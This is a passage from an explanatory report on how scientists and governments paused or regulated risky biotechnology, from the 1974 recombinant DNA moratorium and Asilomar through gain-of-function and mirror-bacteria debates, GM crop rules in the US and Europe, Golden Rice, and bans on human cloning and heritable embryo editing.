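The usual host was *E. coli*. Many strains live in the human gut, where they can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from an animal tumour virus into *E. coli* but gave up the idea because of the danger. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he was shocked to learn two years later that other scientists were requesting plasmids for the same kind of experiment.

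In July 1974 a committee chaired by Berg published a letter in *Science* and *Nature*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One type gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids. The committee admitted that nobody had demonstrated any risk and that the halt would delay worthwhile work. It called for an international meeting early in 1975 and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

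### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

About 150 people from 15 countries, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, starting with strict precautions and relaxing them as they learned more. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) listed some experiments that should still wait, such as those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

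The most useful idea at Asilomar was *biological containment*, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. If someone was careless and the physical barriers failed, the escaped bacteria would still die.

The NIH committee first met the day after the Asilomar conference. The guidelines it drafted came out in June 1976 and were stricter than the conference's recommendations. They set four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added limits on who could enter, and safety cabinets for work that might spray droplets into the air. P3 added inward airflow to keep microbes from drifting out. In P4, scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets.

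Biological containment had three levels. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, which rarely settles in the human gut. EK2 was a weakened version in which no more than one bacterium in 100 million could preserve the added DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 strain that had also passed tests in animals or people.

Each experiment needed a level of each kind. The table gives some of the requirements for "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher cuts up all of an organism's DNA and inserts the pieces at random. The requirements are set out in Singer (1977), *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*.

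| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys, apes and humans | P4, or P3 | EK2 with P4, EK3 with P3 |
| Birds and most other mammals | P3 | EK2 |
| Frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Most plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 | EK1 |

The levels were highest for our closest relatives, whose cells are the most likely to contain hidden viruses that infect people.

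Suppose a biologist in 1977 wanted to copy the chicken gene for ovalbumin, the main protein in egg white. A shotgun experiment with chicken DNA required P3 and EK2, because nobody knew what each fragment contained. If the biologist first purified the gene to 99% and showed that it came with no harmful genes, the requirement fell to either P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once the biologist had isolated bacteria carrying the gene and tested them thoroughly, P2 and EK1 were enough. Researchers therefore had a practical reason to identify and test the DNA they were copying.

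The guidelines also ruled out a few experiments altogether, including any that released altered organisms into the environment.

### Cambridge and Congress

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. On 23 June 1976, the day NIH announced its guidelines, the city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held a public hearing on the research. Two weeks later the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

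The city appointed a review board of seven residents, including a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard 75 hours of testimony and concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

The council adopted nearly all of their recommendations by 9 votes to 0 in February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned experiments that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment, and set a fine of $200 a day for violations. It applied to every laboratory in the city, whereas the NIH guidelines bound only institutions that took federal research money.

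Members of Congress tried to close that gap nationwide. They introduced 16 bills in 1977 and heard more than 100 witnesses, but they disagreed about the details, and no bill reached the floor of either house. Companies could follow the guidelines voluntarily, and 51 had registered their safety committees with NIH by 1983.

In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* (Issues in Science and Technology), Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that scientists' self-regulation was a small part of what worked. They credit the public negotiation in Cambridge and other cities, and note that Cambridge then became a centre of the biotechnology industry. They are right about public trust, and about private laboratories, which only local rules could bind. But the residents' board left the NIH scheme almost intact, so most of the safety rules came from scientists.

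### Looser rules and the first medicine

At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. In December 1978 NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the safest ones. It also let anyone propose a change to the guidelines, and then amended them about every three months.

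The strict early rules had slowed some work. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to copy the human insulin gene, which required a P4 laboratory. They flew to England to use one at Porton Down, a government research site, but found after returning that they had copied the rat insulin gene by mistake. The California company Genentech succeeded first, using a gene that its partners had built from chemicals, which didn't need such strict containment.

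The drug company Eli Lilly then grew the insulin-making bacteria in large tanks. The guidelines required NIH's approval for many experiments of more than ten litres, and companies asked for it though they were not required to. In October 1982 the FDA approved the insulin, its first approval of a medicine made with recombinant DNA. Until then, people with diabetes had injected insulin from pigs and cattle.

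### Why the halt worked

In 1974 only a few groups of scientists were planning these experiments, many of them knew each other, and no company yet had a product to defend. By 1983 thousands of laboratories were using the technique, and a voluntary halt would have been much harder to organise. Most American researchers in the field also depended on NIH for funding, so it could enforce its rules by threatening to withdraw grants.

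The halt covered only two types of experiment, and the letter named the meeting at which scientists would review it, so researchers who complied were giving up months of work rather than their careers. Biological containment then let them do nearly the same experiments more safely. The halt did change what scientists did, since some had already asked for plasmids for the tumour virus work.

The later revisions are a good example of what Collingridge meant by a corrigible decision. NIH began with strict rules, paid for experiments to test the risks, and relaxed the rules when the results justified it, while there was still little at stake commercially.

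### Criticisms

The people who judged the risks were largely those who wanted to do the research. At first all 14 members of the NIH committee were scientists. They asked for outsiders, and two joined in 1976. In 1978 NIH enlarged the committee to 25 voting members and required at least six of them to have knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. But the early rules were too strict, which would be surprising if the scientists had simply been protecting their own interests.

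A more serious criticism is that the Asilomar discussions were too narrow. The summary statement covers accidental harm but not weapons or the ethics of altering plants, animals or people. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA from the start, told The Harvard Crimson that the people debating it "completely ignored the possibility" of deliberate misuse. The Soviet Union was setting up a secret weapons programme at about the time of the halt, and its scientists later engineered plague and anthrax bacteria to resist antibiotics. The rules were meant to prevent accidents, and a voluntary agreement among university biologists could not have stopped the Soviet work.

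It is also hard to show that the guidelines made anyone safer. Talbot reported in 1983 that scientists had made millions of recombinant DNA clones without any demonstrated harm. In one NIH test, mice fed bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus did not become infected. The danger from ordinary work with K-12 was probably small all along, and the strictest precautions prevented little harm. That is less clear for experiments with toxins and dangerous microbes, which have always needed tighter control. The halt was still reasonable in 1974, when nobody had done these tests and waiting did little harm.

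In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the fifty-year-old guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards, including natural disease agents, and require less paperwork for low-risk research, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026). The comment period closed on 19 October.

### The pause on virus research

In 2011 two research teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers agreed to stop such work in January 2012 and resumed it a year later. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Such work is called *gain-of-function* research.

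The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department began using an expert panel to review risky proposals before funding them. Like the 1974 halt, it ended in detailed rules, but it did not settle the argument. Most people at Asilomar had wanted the experiments done and disagreed about precautions, whereas virologists and their critics now disagreed about whether these experiments were worth doing at all. Weakened strains were not much help, because the researchers wanted to study what makes a virus dangerous.

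The covid-19 pandemic intensified the dispute. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function work. About 40 projects stopped, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy that followed. That policy, approved in July 2026, bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including some that make a pathogen spread more easily. The government has thus moved back from detailed to broad steering.

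The American Society for Microbiology objects that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November and covers only federally funded work, though officials are considering rules for private research. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation think the policy's wording is too vague.

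### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life generally uses only one. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to detect it, because they recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

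In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build mirror cells, warned of this danger in *Science*. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerges that they would be safe. They did not think weakened strains would solve the problem, because somebody could engineer the weakness out. They called for coarse steering but, unlike the 1974 letter, set no date for a review.

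Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that mirror life was still hypothetical in July 2026, but that preventing it is proving difficult. One reason is that mirror molecules are useful on their own. The body breaks them down slowly, which could make them good medicines. Scientists therefore have to decide how far towards a whole organism the research may go. Some want a ban or heavy restrictions, as Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, while others think a ban now would be premature.

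The July 2026 policy bars American federal funding for mirror life, but no government had passed a law against creating it by September, according to Huxiu. As in 1974, scientists warned of the danger before there was an industry to resist them. But the American ban leaves private laboratories and other governments free to continue, and one success anywhere could cause the harm.

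## Genetic engineering: crops in the United States and Europe

The NIH guidelines of 1976 barred laboratories from releasing altered organisms into the environment, but by the mid-1980s companies wanted to plant genetically modified (GM) crops. The United States allowed the crops under detailed conditions. Most of Europe kept them out of its fields, although European scientists knew much the same things and faced the question at about the same time.

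### Judging the product or the process

In June 1986 the White House published its Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. Its premise was that genetic engineering isn't dangerous in itself, so agencies could judge each product under existing laws, and Congress passed no new law for genetic engineering.

Bt maize, for example, carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and makes a protein that kills certain caterpillars. The Department of Agriculture considers whether the plant could harm other plants, and the EPA regulates the protein as a pesticide. The company also voluntarily consults the FDA about food safety.

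In practice, regulation also depended on how a crop was made. The Department of Agriculture had authority over plant pests, and it reviewed most GM crops because companies often used a bacterium that infects plants to insert the new gene. In 2011 the department told the lawn-care company Scotts that its authority did not cover a herbicide-tolerant grass made without any pest DNA.

European law regulated plants according to how they were modified. A 1990 directive required authorisation before the release of any plant whose genes had been altered in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination, however harmless the new trait. Experts assess the application and the member states' governments vote on it. If they cannot reach the required majority either way, the European Commission decides. Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops* argues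 that a crop's path to the field therefore depends on the regulatory system, not on the biology of the trait.

Detailed conditions can be hard to enforce once a crop leaves the farm. EPA approved a Bt maize called StarLink for animal feed only, because it could not rule out that the maize's Bt protein caused allergies. In 2000 campaigners found StarLink in taco shells, and food companies recalled about 300 products. StarLink had mixed with other maize because grain from many farms goes through the same elevators and mills. EPA then stopped approving crops for feed alone.

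### The European halt

In 1996, after years of insisting that beef was safe, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. Few Europeans were inclined to trust official assurances about food when, two years later, the EU authorised MON 810, a Bt maize made by the American company Monsanto.

From October 1998 the EU approved no new GM crops or foods. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until there were rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Governments stopped approving applications, although no law imposed this moratorium. The moratorium ended in May 2004, soon after the labelling rules took effect, when the Commission allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn.

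The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the halt had caused "undue delay" and so broke trade rules. It also ruled against six countries' bans on crops the EU had already approved, because the bans were not based on adequate risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU could require approval.

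The ruling made little difference to farming. Since 2004 the EU has authorised only one more GM crop for cultivation, a potato with altered starch from the German company BASF. The EU approved it in 2010, but hardly anyone grew it. BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina in 2012, and a court annulled the authorisation in 2013.

In 2015 the EU let each member state ban GM crops on its territory for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use. The idea was that governments opposed to a crop would then stop voting against its approval across the EU. Nineteen countries have banned MON 810 in all or part of their territory, according to a US government report quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA* (2021). However, MON 810 is still the only GM crop that EU farmers may plant.

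### Who plants GM crops

American farmers adopted GM crops quickly. Herbicide-tolerant varieties, which survive a weedkiller that would kill ordinary plants, rose from 17% of the soybean area in 1997 to 68% in 2001 and 96% in 2025, according to UkrAgroConsult's *GE seed use in US sees uptick*. More than 90% of American maize and cotton is also GM. The country planted 75.4 million hectares of GM crops in 2024, according to AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024*. AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* reports a record world total of 216 million hectares in 2025.

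The EU planted 70,317 hectares of genetically engineered crops in 2024, about a thousandth of the American area. Of these, 906 hectares were in Portugal and the rest were in Spain, according to the EU food safety authority's *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post‐market environmental monitoring report* (Messéan, Devos and colleagues, 2026). In north-eastern Spain, where caterpillars called corn borers do heavy damage, MON 810 has recently made up about 60% of the maize.

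Without the halt, farmers in other European countries with corn borers would probably have planted GM maize, though over a much smaller share of their land than in the United States. Spanish farmers who had a pest problem and their government's permission did plant it. Many farmers might still have avoided GM food crops, because European supermarkets began removing GM ingredients in 1999 in response to shoppers' dislike of them. But most maize is fed to animals, so that dislike would probably have limited maize planting less.

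### Yields, pesticides and profit

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014), the best-known attempt to measure farmers' gains from GM crops, combined 147 studies of soybeans, maize and cotton around the world. On average, GM crops raised yields by 22%, cut pesticide use by 37% and raised farmers' profits by 68%. The results differ greatly between the two main traits.

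| Difference from non-GM crops | Insect-resistant | Herbicide-tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | +25% | +9% |
| Quantity of pesticide | −42% | +2% (not significant) |
| Cost of pesticide | −43% | −25% |
| Farmer's profit | +69% | +64% (not significant) |

Profits rise by much more than yields because farm margins are thin. Suppose a farmer spends $900 on a hectare and sells the crop for $1,000. A harvest 7% larger at the same cost raises the profit from $100 to $170, a gain of 70%.

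The yield gains come from losing less of the crop to pests, since the added genes do not make plants inherently more productive. The gains were therefore 14 percentage points larger in developing countries, where many smallholders cannot control insects well. Klümper and Qaim found no significant difference between industry-funded studies and others.

The yield estimate for rich countries, which is the relevant one for Europe, is much less certain. Studies in academic journals reported yield gains 12 percentage points higher than other reports did. In the meta-analysis's regression, the estimated gain for an insect-resistant crop in a rich country is about 18% from farm surveys published in journals, but only about 6% from those published elsewhere. Klümper and Qaim argue that the reports outside journals include work by campaign groups that falls short of scientific standards, and that journals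 also published small and negative effects.

Critics also object that farmers who buy expensive new seed may be better farmers anyway, which would inflate simple comparisons. Many of the original studies did not report how precise their results were, so Klümper and Qaim could not give more weight to the more precise ones. In 2016 the US National Academies found no sign in national data that genetic engineering had sped up the growth of American yields. Jack Heinemann and colleagues reported in 2014 that Western European maize yields had kept pace with American ones without genetic engineering. But a gain of 5% spread over twenty years is easy to miss in national trends, which also reflect changes in weather, fertiliser and conventional breeding.

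Farm comparisons also appear to understate one benefit, which is that modified crops can reduce pests on farms that don't grow them. William Hutchison and colleagues estimated in 2010 that Bt maize had reduced corn borers across the American Midwest so much that growers of ordinary maize received more than half of the total gain.

Herbicide-tolerant crops have the weaker record. The meta-analysis had only 13 observations of their effect on pesticide quantity. In 2016, Edward Perry and colleagues used records from thousands of American farms and found that growers of herbicide-tolerant soybeans used 28% more herbicide than other soybean growers. Repeated use of the same weedkiller, glyphosate, had favoured weeds that could survive it.

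### What Europe gained and lost

Europe blocked most planting of GM crops but not imports of them. The EU buys about 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, mostly to feed animals, and most of it is GM. At three tonnes a hectare, growing that much takes about 10 million hectares abroad, more than a hundred times the area EU farmers plant with GM maize. Labelling rules helped make this politically possible, because meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed don't need a GM label, although a tin of GM sweetcorn does.

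Europe lost little by giving up cultivation, because it could easily import the crops instead. It also grows little soy or cotton, and its main crop is wheat, which is hardly grown in GM form anywhere. The larger loss was probably in plant breeding. Companies had little reason to develop GM crops that Europe would not approve, so nobody knows which European crops might have been improved.

Europe did avoid the American problem with glyphosate-resistant weeds on GM fields, and shoppers who did not want GM food could choose to avoid it. But Europe's approach has not been shown to have prevented any harm to health. The National Academies found no evidence that food from GM crops is riskier to eat than other food, and Messéan and colleagues found no sign of unexpected harm from MON 810 after more than two decades of planting.

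They are less sure that it will keep working. A few corn borers carry a gene for resistance, and if these mated with each other, resistant insects would soon outnumber the others. Farmers with more than five hectares of MON 810 must therefore plant a refuge of ordinary maize nearby. Susceptible borers survive there and mate with the rare resistant ones, and the Bt plants make enough toxin to kill most of the offspring. In a 2024 survey, 196 of the 204 Spanish farmers who needed a refuge had planted one. Even so, Mediterranean corn borers in north-eastern Spain have shown low susceptibility to the toxin since 2022.

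### Golden Rice

A delay can do much more harm where people lack a substitute. Golden Rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer published the first version of Golden Rice in 2000. The Philippines did not issue a permit for farmers to grow it until July 2021, according to PhilRice (2024), the government rice institute that developed it there.

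Supporters of Golden Rice blame its delay on the approval rules and on campaigns by Greenpeace and others. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life because of a decade's delay. They assumed that the rice was ready around 2000, but the first version contained too little beta-carotene to help much, and a far better one came only in 2005. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that the main obstacle was the rice itself, since the lines in field trials yielded less than ordinary varieties. Activists destroyed a Philippine trial plot in 2013, but it was one of several sites.

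Both explanations are partly right, and they are connected. Regulators approve one particular insertion of the new genes at a time, and the tests are expensive, so the developers had to commit early to a single line. That line turned out to have the new DNA in the middle of a gene that controls growth, and they had to start again with another. With cheaper approval they could have carried several lines forward. Nobody has established how much of the twenty-one years this explains.

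Vitamin A capsules also reduced the harm. Deficiency among young Filipino children fell from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008, before any farmer grew Golden Rice.

In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permit on a petition from Greenpeace and Masipag, a farmers' group. The Inquirer reports that the court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crop's effects. SEARICE (2024), a regional farming organisation, welcomed the ruling and said the promised vitamin A was not worth the possible harm. Genetic Literacy Project's *Philippines court bungled its interpretation of the precautionary principle* (2024) objects that the 1992 Rio Declaration uses that phrase differently. The declaration says that a lack of full certainty is no excuse for putting off measures against serious environmental damage. It does not require proof of safety, and no new crop could meet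 a demand for full certainty.

The Manila Bulletin (2025) reported that the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025. Philippine farmers meanwhile planted 709,000 hectares of GM maize in 2024, according to ISAAA (2026), which promotes biotech crops.

### Europe's law on new genomic techniques

Gene editing reopened Europe's argument over GM crops. Tools such as CRISPR let breeders change a plant's DNA at a chosen place, often without adding any foreign gene. Breeders had for decades used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, and the EU's 2001 directive on GM organisms exempted the resulting plants. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover newer methods, so a plant with one deliberate change needed full GM approval even though plants with thousands of random mutations remained exempt.

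The ruling was also hard to enforce. If an edited plant has the same DNA as a conventionally bred one, no laboratory test can tell them apart, so border inspectors could not identify it. The Commission proposed a new law in 2023. The member states backed it on 21 April 2026, with 18 of 27 in favour, according to Inf'OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs*. Those countries had 66.59% of the EU's population, just above the required 65%. Parliament approved the text unchanged on 17 June.

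The law divides edited plants into two categories, and the dividing line appears in the Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026). To count as category 1, a plant must have only changes that could also arise in nature or through conventional breeding:

- The breeder may delete DNA of any length, but may replace or insert no more than 20 of its chemical letters at one place, unless the inserted DNA comes from plants that breeders could have crossed with the crop.
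- There may be at most three such small edits or deletions in each stretch of DNA that codes for a protein.
- There may be at most 20 changes in total for each set of chromosomes, so bread wheat, with six sets, may have three times as many as maize, with two.

Category 1 plants are exempt from the GM rules once officials have checked that they qualify. Their seed bags must be labelled, but food made from them need not be. All other edited plants are in category 2. They still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labels, and member states may still ban their cultivation (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

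The law steers in detail through its numerical limits, but it also steers broadly by purpose. A plant edited to tolerate herbicides or to make a known insecticide, the two traits behind most of the world's GM crops, cannot be in category 1, however small the edit. Europe has therefore opened an easier route for disease-resistant potatoes or drought-tolerant wheat, while the kinds of crop that American farmers adopted stay under the old approval process. Crops with genes from unrelated species, such as MON 810, also stay under the old rules.

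Austria voted against the law, arguing in a statement that the limits have no scientific basis (Council of the European Union, 2026). The cut-off of 20 letters is partly arbitrary, since a plant's safety does not change at the twenty-first letter. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2024) notes that edited farm animals and microbes still have no such route.

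The law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and until then edited plants remain under the GM rules, according to the European Commission. Under its *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, the Commission plans to adopt the detailed testing requirements in early 2028, almost thirty years after the halt began.

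## Genetic engineering: cloning and inheritable changes in humans

Europe will soon let farmers grow some gene-edited plants after little more than a check on what the breeder changed. No country explicitly allows anyone to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited human embryo, and many governments banned this before anybody had the tools to do it.

### What the bans cover

*Reproductive cloning* means making a baby with the same DNA as an existing person. A scientist would remove the nucleus from an egg, replace it with the nucleus of one of that person's body cells, prompt the egg to divide, and place the embryo in a womb. The child would be like an identical twin born years later. Cloning for research starts the same way, but the embryo stays in a dish and scientists take cells from it.

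*Inheritable genome editing* means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm and then using it to start a pregnancy. The change can reach every cell of the child, including those that make eggs or sperm, so it can pass to later generations.

Gene treatments for patients change only non-reproductive cells, such as those in the blood or liver, so the patient's children do not inherit the changes or any harm they cause. In 2023 the FDA approved such a treatment for sickle cell disease, the first to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

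### Laws after Dolly

In February 1997 scientists near Edinburgh announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's udder cell. It had taken 277 attempts to get one lamb. Within two weeks President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning. Japan made reproductive cloning a crime in 2000. The British government thought its 1990 embryo law already covered cloning, until the High Court ruled in November 2001 that the law left out clones because its definition of an embryo mentioned fertilisation. Parliament passed a ban within three weeks, with up to ten years in prison.

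The United States still has no federal law against cloning a person, although several states ban it and the FDA says anyone who wants to try needs its permission. The House of Representatives passed bans in 2001 and 2003, but the bills also covered cloning for research, and the Senate would not agree to ban that.

The same disagreement prevented a world treaty. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a ban on reproductive cloning alone, which almost every government opposed, but the United States and others insisted that the treaty also ban cloning for research. In March 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a nonbinding declaration, adopted by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, that asks countries to prohibit all human cloning incompatible with human dignity.

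Europe did get a treaty, the Oviedo Convention, which the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, opened for signature in April 1997. It allows changes to a person's genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to alter the genome of any descendants. A 1998 protocol added a ban on cloning people. Twenty-nine countries had joined the convention by 2020, but Britain, which found it too strict, and Germany, which found it too lax, had not.

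*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries for rules on embryo editing and found relevant documents in 96. The counts below come from the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, by a co-author of the survey.

| Policy in the 96 countries | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Editing embryos only in the laboratory |
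|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited, with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear | 3 | 6 |
| No policy | 18 | 56 |

Most of these countries have therefore steered by purpose, forbidding the use of edited embryos to make babies without addressing laboratory work. The center campaigns against inheritable editing, but it published the passages it relied on for each country. The bigger weakness is that the survey counted guidelines and codes of conduct as well as laws. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn, who co-wrote the survey, explained in *Response to Levrier re* (2021) that they had classified what the texts permit, without examining each one in its national context. A guideline may carry no penalty, and the first person to edit babies did it in a country that had only a guideline against it.

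### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. Twin girls were born in 2018, and a third child later.

The experiment had little medical justification. Fertility clinics can already wash sperm so that a father with HIV does not pass on the virus. According to Dr He's own data, one twin kept a working copy of CCR5, so she could still catch HIV.

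Several American scientists knew of Dr He's plans and did not report him. Antonio Regalado, a reporter at *MIT Technology Review*, found documents about the trial in a Chinese registry and published the story on 25 November 2018, just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. Dr He then announced the births in online videos.

According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, the summit's organisers said that clinical trials were too risky for now but that it was time to define a responsible path towards them. A few months later Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, and other prominent scientists called in *Nature* for a moratorium on inheritable editing. They supported treatments for patients and laboratory research on embryos.

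In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced Dr He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. It also convicted two collaborators and found that the team had forged ethics documents. The charge was practising medicine illegally, because the guideline against implanting edited embryos was not a criminal law. China later amended its criminal code to punish implanting edited or cloned human embryos with up to seven years in prison, as BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* explains.

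Dr He says the three children are healthy, but nobody has independently examined them, according to Zimmer (2026), writing in *The New York Times*.

### Start-ups and the proposed ten-year halt

Every year since 2015, Congress has added a paragraph to the yearly spending bill that stops the FDA from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. This in effect makes such trials illegal in the United States.

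Companies began to test this barrier in 2025. Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur, announced Manhattan Project, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, and said it would edit embryos openly. NPR (2025) called it the first company to publish such plans, and reported that some observers expected the Trump administration to relax the rules. A second company, Bootstrap Bio, emphasised intelligence as well as disease. Fortune (2025) reported that a third, Preventive, had raised $30 million from backers including Brian Armstrong, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and the husband of OpenAI's chief executive. Reporters who spoke to KQED said that Preventive's executives had privately described finding a couple willing to take part. The company's founder called that inaccurate and said there would be no baby until research had shown the method to be safe.

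The Center for Genetics and Society noted that Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio had both closed by the spring of 2026 because of money troubles and internal conflict. Tie then started another company, Origin Genomics. It hopes to prove that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks, according to Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026).

In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on inheritable gene editing in humans. According to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), they want stronger laws, no academic or financial rewards for researchers who violate the moratorium, and limits on access to the necessary equipment and materials. They have a commercial interest, since their members sell treatments for patients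 and a baby harmed by editing could turn the public against all gene editing. In November, as the start-ups attracted attention, they repeated the call in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

After gene-edited babies were born in China, Japan considered passing a law but kept to guidelines, which carried no penalties (Science Japan, 2025). On 17 July 2026 its parliament made it a crime to implant an edited embryo in a woman or an animal, punishable by up to ten years in prison, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. Researchers may still edit embryos in the laboratory if they send the government their plan and wait 60 days, during which officials can order changes.

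### How many people want it

A ban is weak evidence about whether bans work when there is little demand for what it prohibits. Demand for embryo editing to prevent inherited disease is small because clinics can already create embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test them, and implant a healthy one.

If both parents carry one faulty copy of the gene behind cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of the disease. With five embryos, the chance that all are affected is about one in a thousand. Screening fails completely only in rare cases, such as when both parents have the disease, because then every embryo will have it.

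A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that such couples account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) also cites a 2020 report by the American and British science academies, which estimated that there were up to 200 such couples in India for the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and perhaps thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease. Few of the African couples could afford IVF, let alone editing.

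More people might want editing for other reasons. Paula Amato, a fertility doctor who advises Preventive, mentions older women who produce only a few embryos and might want to repair one instead of discarding it. But the leading methods edit an embryo before it is old enough to test, so a clinic would have to edit healthy embryos as well. At a meeting in California in 2025, the biologist Max Berry argued that the only real use of inheritable editing is enhancement, such as making children taller or cleverer.

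Nobody can offer that yet. Hundreds or thousands of genes influence such traits, and Dieter Egli, a geneticist at Columbia University, told Zimmer that he doubts anyone can safely change more than a handful in one embryo. Even single changes are unreliable. In 2020 Egli's team used CRISPR on embryos with a gene for blindness, and the repair failed in about half of them, sometimes destroying a whole chromosome. In June 2026 the team reported much cleaner results with *base editing*, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. Some embryos were still mosaics, with both edited and unedited cells.

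Mosaics are hard to detect because a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If editing failed in a tenth of an embryo's cells, a sample of five would contain no unedited cells 59% of the time.

### Whether the bans did anything

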